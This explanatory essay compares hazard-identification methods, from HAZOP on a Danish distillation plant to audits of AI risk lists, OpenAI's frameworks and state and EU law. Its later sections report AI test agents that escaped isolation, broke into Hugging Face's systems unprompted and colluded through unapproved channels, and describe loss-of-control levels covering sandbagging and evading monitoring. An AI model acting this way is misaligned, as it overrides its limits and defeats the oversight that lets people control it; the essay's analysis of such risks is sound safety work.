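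Even when both companies found a hazard, they often disagreed about its severity. Of the 35 hazards on both final lists, they gave 23 the same severity. They differed by one grade on seven, by two grades on three and by three grades on two, where one company rated the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of these differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Where a difference had no such explanation, a severity cut-off between the two ratings would remove the hazard from one company's analysis and keep it in the other's, although both had found it.

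### Scores against accident records

A researcher can check a hazard list against past accidents instead of relying on a second team's imagination. Caseley and colleagues summarise industrial experiments of this kind by Suokas, who measured hazard-identification methods in three ways. "Reliability" is the share of all hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found. "Coverage" is the share that one method found, counting only hazards of the type it is designed to look for. "Validity" is the share of hazards in accident reports that the method found.

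HAZOP scored 89 per cent for coverage and 71 per cent for validity, so it missed 29 per cent of the hazards in the accident reports. The gap between the scores may partly reflect how Suokas defined them, because an accident involving something HAZOP does not look for can lower the validity score but not the coverage score. The validity score is therefore more relevant to a company that wants to prevent accidents.

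His results also show how much the hazards found depend on who does the analysis. Reliability for HAZOP reached 100 per cent in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50 per cent when he included the deviations that could lead to an accident and the permanent conditions that made one more likely. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysis missed more than 40 per cent of the hazards in one subsystem. Comparing two methods using only one team for each can therefore be misleading, because the better score may be due to the better team.

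Accident reports are an incomplete reference list too. They include only hazards that have already done harm, so they favour frequent ones. If a hazard causes one accident in 1,000 years of operation and the records cover 100 years, it has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in them. HAZOP could therefore have found 71 per cent of the hazards in the reports but a much smaller share of the rare ones.

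Knowing the outcome also affects the scoring, and can raise or lower a team's score. Suppose a HAZOP team wrote "leak from pipe", and the pipe later burst because a cleaning fluid had corroded it. A lenient scorer would count the hazard as identified, while a strict one would say the team had missed the cleaning fluid, which seems obvious only because the scorer has read the accident report.

### Three methods on one distillation unit

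Taylor and colleagues compared what different methods found by applying them in turn to a single plant. Risø and the Danish chemical company Grindsted Products analysed a new unit for separating methanol from urethane, following it from the first drawings to its start-up in November 1980. Methanol vapour is poisonous, but the greater danger was fire. The designers wanted to ensure that no single equipment failure or operating error could release liquid from the plant.

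| Stage | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Disturbances such as high pressure in each of seven vessels and other sections | 12 changes |
| Action error analysis | Mistakes and equipment faults at each of 15 operating steps | 23 changes |
| Hazard tree | A checklist drawn from about 2,000 accidents | 1 change to procedures |
| Final checks and start-up | The finished plant | 20 problems |

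The 23 changes include two entries that the published list marks as deleted. These counts don't give a miss rate for HAZOP, because a change is not the same as a hazard and the designers would have made about half of the HAZOP changes later anyway. The order of the methods also affects the counts, since a team that began with action error analysis might have found some of the problems credited to HAZOP.

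Taylor and colleagues considered their version of HAZOP complete in principle, because any disturbance in a vessel must change something measurable, such as temperature, pressure or level. But the team did not have the operating procedures when it carried out the HAZOP. A batch plant passes through many normal states, and a valve that should be open at one step may be dangerous if it is still open at the next. The HAZOP team hadn't considered that one valve might remain open from an earlier step. The action error analysis found this hazard because it followed the procedure step by step.

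The same analysis found that a storage tank outside the study's official boundary needed a device to stop a vacuum from forming in it. The analysts noticed this because they kept tracing the effects of an error past that boundary. They also asked what each valve was for, which HAZOP had not required, and found that one of two valves was unnecessary.

The result indirectly supports advocates of STPA. For each action, the Risø team asked what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, for too long or not at all, or did the wrong thing. These questions closely resemble STPA's four kinds of unsafe command and revealed problems that questions about temperature and pressure had missed. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment, warn that HAZOP and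 FMEA do not guarantee completeness, and argue that only a system approach can. The distillation unit results support their warning more than their case for a system approach, since 20 problems remained after analysts had examined the vessels, the operator's actions and a large collection of past accidents.

The quality of the prompts also seems to matter. In an earlier HAZOP of a larger plant that the company never built, the team recorded nine potential disturbances for five vessels that corresponded to vessels in the distillation unit. For the distillation unit, the team used forms with common causes already printed on them and recorded 19. Some of the increase must come from practice, because the team had already studied similar equipment. Taylor and colleagues still thought the printed causes were a real improvement. They observed that the list stimulated people's imagination towards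 the end of a long session, when patience was running out.

A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the car experiment, where a printed list made people forget what was not on it. The students in that experiment only had to divide 100 failures among the listed categories. The Danish engineers had to work out whether each listed cause could occur in a particular vessel and what would follow, and their form left space for other causes. A list is probably more useful as a set of questions to work through than as a set of headings to fill.

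### What the start-up revealed

Many of the 20 problems were ordinary for a new plant. Flanges leaked when the plant first heated up, and sunlight made the controller's display unreadable. Engineers replaced the controller three times before they got one that worked. Someone had fitted a valve backwards, and several engineers examined it without noticing because it looked correct.

Some of the other missed hazards could not have been found by any analysis based on drawings. For example, two drain taps pointed at the covering of a nearby pipe, so anyone who opened them would be splashed with hot water. The drawings did not show the taps in enough detail for the team to foresee this. In another case, the residue foamed slowly and workers could not fill a drum in one go. The foaming was still hard to explain after it had happened.

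In two cases the team had identified the hazard but dealt with it badly. It had considered that the product might freeze and block the condenser, but thought this unlikely to be serious because it expected the cooling water to be warm enough and a safety disc to relieve the pressure. In practice the water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages were more frequent. Taylor and colleagues think that solving a different blockage problem had distracted the team from the condenser.

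The other case was the most dangerous of the 20. A single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time, even when the kettle was full of boiling methanol. The designers had set out to make this impossible. The team had identified the general problem during the design and made several changes to address it, but the form that recorded the remaining work was ambiguous, and nobody finished that work. A simple check of the plant's boundary during the start-up period exposed the fault. Someone who scored the team only on the hazards it had written down would have counted this one as found.

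## What audits of AI risk lists have found

Researchers check AI risk lists against other people's lists and against records of harm, just as engineers check a HAZOP team's work. The largest reference list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks collected from published lists. Its March 2026 edition contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

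For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues looked for documents that propose their own classification of AI risks across countries and industries. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint databases for work that mentioned AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Adding references, citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records.

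Two team members screened the titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped once 50 records in a row were irrelevant and some other minimum conditions were met, which left 9,343 records unread. They tested this method on four papers they already knew were relevant. It found three, but the software had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down, which they attribute to a bug. A second model found it within two records. The same check isn't possible for relevant papers the team didn't know about.

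The MIT AI Risk Repository began with 43 documents: 21 from a database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts. People have since recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The database search therefore supplied only 21 of the 74 documents, though it could not have found anything published after April 2024. New lists continue to add entries. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the nine documents added in December 2025 brought about 200 new risk categories.

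Slattery and colleagues excluded theses, book chapters, commentaries and anything not in English from the repository, as well as documents about one country, one industry or one AI tool. After registering their plan, they added two rules, which excluded documents about a single category of risk and documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. They disclose both additions, the number of documents they dropped at each stage, and their main reasons for rejecting those they read in full, so outsiders can challenge the rules.

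The rule against single-category documents matters most for completeness. A researcher who notices a new kind of harm will often write about that harm alone, so it may not enter the repository until somebody includes it in a broader list. The 74 documents include neither Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk nor Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, although the repository has headings for parts of their subject, such as loss of human agency. The rule also leaves room for judgement, since Slattery and colleagues admitted Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks even though all its entries fall under one heading.

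The AI Risk Repository sorts its entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Each taxonomy is adapted from an existing one, with categories changed where the entries didn't fit.

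The domain taxonomy started from a widely cited 2022 list of language-model risks, whose lead author, Weidinger, worked at DeepMind. The list had six areas, but no suitable place for failures of the AI system itself, attacks on AI systems, or competition between developers. Fitting other people's entries into the list made these omissions obvious.

### Which hazards the published lists include

Each document covers between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with a median of 8. The table lists the five most common and five least common subdomains.

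| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
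| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |

Most of the documents cover slow social harms. About 77 per cent include at least one socioeconomic or environmental harm, such as rising inequality or the concentration of power. If a developer's list contains none of these, the developer more likely screened them out than failed to think of them. Only five documents mention multi-agent risks, though, so a developer could read dozens of lists without coming across the idea.

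These percentages measure how often documents mention a hazard, not how likely or severe it is, which Slattery and colleagues did not record. The ranking also depends on whether one counts documents or entries. Multi-agent risks appear in a third as many documents as competitive dynamics but account for more entries, because an author who divides a subject finely contributes more of them. Many of the 1,725 entries also overlap. Dozens of documents list discrimination, for example, each in its own words.

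The same word can also refer to different dangers. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens. A reader who compares two lists by their headings would mistake these two dangers for the same one.

Sixty-two per cent of the entries concern harm after deployment and only 13 per cent concern harm before it. The rest cover both stages or don't specify one. Slattery and colleagues cannot say what the right balance is, but they warn that attention to released products could distract people from dangers that arise during development.

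### OpenAI's framework compared with the repository

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used the 24 subdomains to audit OpenAI's list. They matched every risk that OpenAI prioritizes for evaluation or research to a subdomain.

| Treatment in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Number of subdomains | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
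| Evaluation of some of the risks | 3 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities; governance failure |
| Some research, but no systematic evaluation | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness; competitive dynamics |
| Neither | 18 | All the others, including discrimination, privacy, fraud, loss of human agency and multi-agent risks |

OpenAI therefore gives no priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 subdomains. Of the three subdomains in the top row, one includes two of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. The third category, AI self-improvement, accounts for the other two subdomains. The framework covers even the top row only partly. Under weapons, for example, it includes no evaluation of whether a model could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

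The entry for competitive dynamics is generous to OpenAI. It credits the company for a clause that allows it, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the clause would make OpenAI more willing to release a dangerous system. Without that credit, 19 subdomains would get neither evaluation nor research.

Developers may still test for hazards in a subdomain that is not a priority. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucinations, bias, fairness and the identification of people in images, among other things. But its framework has no thresholds for these hazards, so a bad result would not trigger the safeguards it specifies for biology or cybersecurity.

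The count does not show why OpenAI left out each subdomain. Coggins and colleagues object to three of its criteria ("measurable", "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable") because a capability can enable severe harm without meeting them. They did not assess the 21 subdomains against all five criteria, though, and some might fail on severity alone, which would weaken the case against the other criteria. Saeri, a co-author of the paper, also helped to create the repository, so the audit is not independent of the list it uses as a standard.

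Their broader conclusion, that the framework guarantees nothing, depends partly on their definitions. They call an action "demanded" only if nobody can work around the demand, and they describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Any voluntary policy would fail that test. The count of subdomains is more useful because another company's framework could score higher or lower on it.

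### What companies forbid their customers to do

OpenAI also has a much broader list in its acceptable use policy. Companies that offer AI models publish these policies to set out what customers may not do with the models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 such policies from nine developers with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and mainland China. The researchers read every line and extracted 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. They avoided using language models for this, in case the models invented something.

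OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Stability AI each cover more than 70 per cent of the 45 categories, with a mention without detail counted as half. OpenAI has therefore considered many hazards for which its safety framework sets no threshold, and has made its customers responsible for them. Bans on customer conduct, like OpenAI's limits on political campaigning, do little to help a customer who follows the rules, such as one who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot.

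More than ten of the 13 sets of company policies mention attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, but only six mention the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Government policies tend to describe broad social concerns and often omit specific dangers that companies ban, such as a model that encourages self-harm.

A longer list can also reflect political pressure. DeepSeek has the widest coverage and is the only one of the companies that serves customers in all three jurisdictions. Some company policies forbid "subverting state power" or "damaging state interests", and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* uses the word censorship for Chinese regulators' efforts to enforce such bans. An auditor who counted every ban as a safety measure would give companies credit for suppressing dissent.

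The choice of documents also affects these results. The researchers left out policies from Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because those policies were too general to add new categories. This probably makes companies as a group look more thorough than they are. The researchers also excluded frontier safety frameworks because they wanted legal prohibitions to compare with government rules. Their comparison therefore can't be combined with Coggins and colleagues' count into a single score for OpenAI.

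### Lists compared with recorded incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers list with harm that has already happened. They collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a developer's description of a model and, ideally, its risks. The team used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into the repository's seven domains. They did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors catalogue reports of harm, mostly from the news. For researchers' views, they used an earlier edition of the repository, with 967 entries.

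Only 14 per cent of the cards had a section on risk, and in nearly 53,000 of those the developer had not added the information requested in the template. In total, 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent, described any risks.

The table shows the risks and incidents by domain. The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the other five.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
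|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus failures of the AI system itself | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 per cent of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

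Malicious use is more than five times as common among incidents as among the risks developers name, which is fairly strong evidence that developers' lists underrepresent it. But the developers' percentages include repeated text, and 96 per cent of the risk sections were exact copies of others. The figures may therefore reflect a few popular model cards more than what most developers believe.

The evidence against researchers is weaker. The gap between 17 and 22 per cent is small, and when Rao and colleagues tested their sorting method on the repository, it agreed with the human coders only 83 per cent of the time. Many of the disagreements involved malicious use or misinformation, which overlap with other domains. A hazard can also be covered despite having a low share. If fraud is one of 20 hazards on a list, it makes up only 5 per cent of the entries, but an assessor who follows the list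 will still check for it. In the repository's latest edition, 37 per cent of the documents mention fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

Researchers name socioeconomic and environmental harms more than four times as often as the incident database records them. Rao and colleagues call this emphasis forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but the same gap would appear if researchers exaggerated these harms.

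### What incident databases record

The 869 incidents came from 4,406 media reports, so the database depends on what journalists notice and choose to report. Reporters probably favour AI harms with a clear victim and culprit over gradual ones, much as the newspapers in Slovic and colleagues' study gave homicide more coverage than disease.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. In the database, a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as one incident, and so does an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people could also count as one incident, or about 0.1 per cent of the total.

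Incident records leave out hazards that have not yet caused an accident, so a hazard's absence from the records doesn't justify leaving it off a list. A listed hazard with no recorded incidents may be imaginary, rare, well controlled or still to come. The records do reveal a gap when a list leaves out a recorded harm that fits its stated scope. Fraud is missing from OpenAI's Tracked Categories despite all the recorded cases, but this doesn't prove an oversight, because OpenAI tracks only harms above its severity threshold.

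### Deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety work neglects two harms, deskilling and addiction, that seldom produce a reportable incident. Deskilling is the loss of a person's abilities through reliance on AI, as when a student who always asks a chatbot for essays stops learning to write them. Addiction here means emotional attachment to an AI system or dependence on it.

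Researchers searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, for keywords on various harms. Developers had written about discrimination from the beginning and paid growing attention to cyberattacks and weapons, but they said very little about deskilling or addiction. A similar search of leading AI conferences found that about 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with cognitive or mental health, while more than 2,000 concerned AI safety in general. The search found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction.

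These numbers probably understate the existing work, because the conference search covered only titles and abstracts, and a paper can discuss dependence without using the search terms. A small number of papers also doesn't prove that a harm is serious. As evidence of seriousness, Chalkidis and Søgaard rely on separate studies that link heavy AI use to cognitive decline and addiction.

Risk lists do cover the subject. A third of the repository's documents mention overreliance, and the repository's description of lost human agency includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The neglect seems to begin when developers and engineers choose what to work on. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, which they admit are largely their own perception. Companies must comply with laws against some other harms, they profit when people use their products more, and academic researchers tend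 to follow the companies' interests.

Audits have also found that some harms are easier to detect than others. A tester can find a violent image by looking at a single output, but detecting dependence on an AI system may require following a person through many conversations. Developers who list only measurable hazards will therefore tend to exclude dependence, even if nobody intends to.

The broad headings make the omission harder to notice. A company that warns users to check a chatbot's medical advice can claim to have addressed "overreliance and unsafe use", because that heading covers both bad advice and emotional dependence. An auditor who worked through the 24 subdomains might accept the claim without asking about dependence.

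### Omissions that the lists share

The repository combines many lists, so it should catch a hazard that most of them miss, as long as their authors worked independently. Slattery and colleagues found usable categories in 72 of the documents. Suppose that each of the 72 had a 7 per cent chance of including a certain hazard, which is about the rate for multi-agent risks. The chance that all of them would miss it is

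0.93⁷² ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. For a more obscure hazard, with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each document, the chance that all 72 would miss it rises to 48 per cent.

The lists are not independent. Weidinger is the lead author of three of them, and Hendrycks, Wirtz and Bengio each lead two. People who write risk lists also read earlier ones. If the 72 documents provided only as much variety as 20 independent lists, the chance of missing the first hazard would be 23 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Adding more lists from the same group of authors would do little to reduce that chance.

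Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews to ensure "comprehensive risk consideration". This would be a clear improvement for a company whose current list covers eight subdomains. But the checklist can't reveal a hazard that none of the source documents mention.

Other organisations then inherit the same gaps. The MIT AI Risk Repository website describes a framework of safety controls built on the repository and a tracker that sorts real incidents by the repository's taxonomy. The repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have matched more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. If the risk taxonomy has no heading for a hazard, the researchers cannot record which laws address it, so a law that covers the hazard would get the same score as one that doesn't.

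## How laws and the incidents of 2026 tested the exclusions

Legislators now write their own hazard lists, which can require a developer to address a hazard it had screened out. This happened at OpenAI in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet new legal requirements. Two months later, AI agents it was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI decided to rewrite its original framework.

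### How the EU, California and New York define the risks

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts completed in July 2025. The Code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must examine: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

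Signatories also have to search for other risks. They consider five broad types of harm (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), list the risks that their model could create, and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The case is stronger if the harm is fast or hard to reverse, but neither is required. Under OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, a hazard must be instantaneous or irremediable to become a Tracked Category.

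A European list could therefore include gradual disempowerment while people could still reverse it. But developers look for other risks themselves, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer that stopped at the four named risks should have found a fifth.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has a closed list. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

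- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Act makes exceptions for lawful activity by the federal government, for information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, and for harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The information exception resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, but OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while a developer in California compares it with today's non-AI sources. Under either baseline, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot also gives it. The exception for other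 software could matter when many AI systems cause harm together, because each developer could argue that its model contributed very little.

The words "single incident" exclude most accumulative harm. The medical chatbot in the earlier example causes $200 billion in harm a year, 200 times California's $1 billion threshold, but no single mistake comes close to that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's list includes manipulation. If a model persuaded an official to make a disastrous decision, the case would fall outside the definition, however many people died, unless the model had also escaped control or committed one of the named crimes.

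### What OpenAI put back on its list

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both California and the EU, covers all four of the EU's named risks. It therefore includes several hazards that OpenAI had demoted or removed in April 2025.

| Hazard | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Removed | Listed, but without levels of capability |
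| Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Research Categories | Partly covered by "loss of control", with three exploratory levels |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Listed under CBRN, but the upper two levels describe only biological and chemical threats |

The threshold is also lower. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $50 billion cyberattack in the earlier example falls below that threshold but is 50 times the newer one. OpenAI's wording is slightly narrower than California's because it mentions deaths but not serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would meet the legal definition, but a reader of OpenAI's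 version could miss that.

OpenAI restored manipulation to its list of risks thirteen months after removing it, but did not argue that it now met the five criteria. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage and calls its approach "exploratory". It prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring models after release, and sets no level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back. In the NRC's terms, manipulation is still a known omission without a bounding analysis.

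OpenAI's preference for monitoring partly follows from how it describes the hazard. The EU's definition covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. Investigators can often detect a campaign after release because it involves many accounts and messages. They would be much less likely to notice one long conversation between a model and a minister, and might notice it only after the minister had acted.

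Loss of control received more attention. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the lowest of its three levels, a model may subtly underperform on a test when told to. At the second, it can reliably evade detection by several kinds of evaluation. At the third, even close monitoring of its reasoning can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these levels as exploratory too, except where they concern AI self-improvement, which the company was already tracking.

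The new framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That exception follows SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### The case for restoring persuasion

Evidence that AI systems are very persuasive would be more relevant to some of the five criteria than to others. An example would be a study finding that they were three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

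Such a study would be most relevant to the "measurable" criterion, because researchers can count donations and compare the results with those of human canvassers. OpenAI could run a similar test before each release, which would weaken its case for relying on monitoring afterwards. The test would still not measure influence over a whole country, the level that OpenAI described as "high" in 2023.

The result would also have some bearing on whether the risk is "net new", because a campaign in 2021 could hire canvassers, but not thousands who were each three times as effective as a professional. The study would offer much less evidence on severity and irremediability, since a donation to charity is not a catastrophe. OpenAI's stated reason for removing persuasion referred to its definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could accept the result and still leave persuasion off its list of Tracked Categories.

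The result could also undermine a bounding analysis like the earlier one, which assumed that a model was as persuasive as the best human campaigner. If AI systems were more persuasive than that, the assumption would be too optimistic to give an upper limit.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had objected to the removal when OpenAI announced it. He agreed that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response but denied that this excused OpenAI from assessing it. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to evaluate the company's argument, and its answer favored restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. That answer is weak evidence, but the change would have been modest, committing OpenAI to study persuasion without setting a threshold.

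### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released.

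OpenAI said the attack was evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is close to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. OpenAI has no Tracked Category or Research Category for multi-agent risks.

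News reports mention no deaths or injuries, so the incident was far below both of OpenAI's severity thresholds. It also fits poorly with the reporting rules in California's SB 53, which define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as death or injury from loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but exempts tests designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception, so lawyers could argue over whether the exemption applies.

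There have apparently been other incidents like the break-in. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic later found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the incidents may not have been equally serious.

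### Was autonomy in the wrong category?

One explanation is that OpenAI had misclassified the relevant hazards. Its agents pursued a goal over many steps, without direction, and defeated the controls around them. Those abilities fall under long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI listed only as Research Categories. The company has described the incident in similar terms, calling it a "warning shot" and saying that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times.

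OpenAI's account of its monitoring also supports this explanation. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If undermining safeguards had been a Tracked Category, OpenAI would have needed established tests for it, and those tests might have shown that its estimate was too low.

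OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework complicates the argument, because it had already listed loss of control in May and included evading a developer's control in the definition. But the framework's levels were exploratory and it dealt mainly with released models, so the entry gave OpenAI little reason to change how it ran a test in July. TEPCO had similarly considered a large tsunami without building defences against it.

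### Or did the rules start too late?

The other explanation is that OpenAI had listed the right hazard but applied its safeguards at the wrong stage. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, and OpenAI was testing for it when the break-in happened. The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to require safeguards against misalignment when a system had both dangerous skills and autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, welcomed the framework's prominent treatment of misalignment during internal deployment but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

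However, a test is not a deployment, not even an internal one, and the framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The first model OpenAI designated as Critical was Astra, in September, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the model behind the breach as a different one. The development requirement therefore did not apply to the model behind the breach.

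This is the more convincing of the two explanations. Even if OpenAI had promoted long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards to Tracked Categories in 2025 and had rated the model High in both, the framework would have required sufficient safeguards only before release. Promotion would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to rate the model Critical before the test or to take more care than its rules required.

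Tying safeguards to test results also creates a circular problem. A developer has to run a model to learn how dangerous it is, and may need to weaken some safeguards to get an accurate answer. If the strongest protection begins only after a model receives the highest rating, the tests that could justify that rating take place without that protection. In the earlier STPA example, evaluators appeared only as people who send results to a release board. An analyst who also treated them as controllers, with the power to start and stop a test, would have asked when starting one could be unsafe.

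California made a similar argument when Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. CBS News also reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the dispute.

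Bonta and Pachocki disagree about what OpenAI knew. If OpenAI knew the model was dangerous, it failed to act on a hazard it had already identified, as EDF did when it postponed work on the dykes at Blayais. If OpenAI underestimated the model, its list was adequate but it measured the danger poorly. The list already included cybersecurity, so a missing entry was not the cause in either case.

### The decision to rewrite the framework

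On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, it did so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that OpenAI had imagined in the document, most of which dated from 2023. In the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI did not regard the changes solely as a response to the breach.

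OpenAI changed some of its practices before it changed the text. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes stricter isolation of research systems and software that looks for suspicious behaviour and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In a two-day attack, an alert after 30 minutes would come about 1 per cent of the way through. Constantin reports that this monitoring became mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards for these models therefore start during training and no longer wait for a Critical rating.

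It is less clear who at OpenAI now looks for new hazards. The 2023 framework assigned the Preparedness team to watch for unlisted categories of risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A safety case could make omissions easier to see, because its writers have to argue that the whole activity is safe. But Wisakanto and colleagues warned that the writers can also define a risk out of scope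 before the argument begins.

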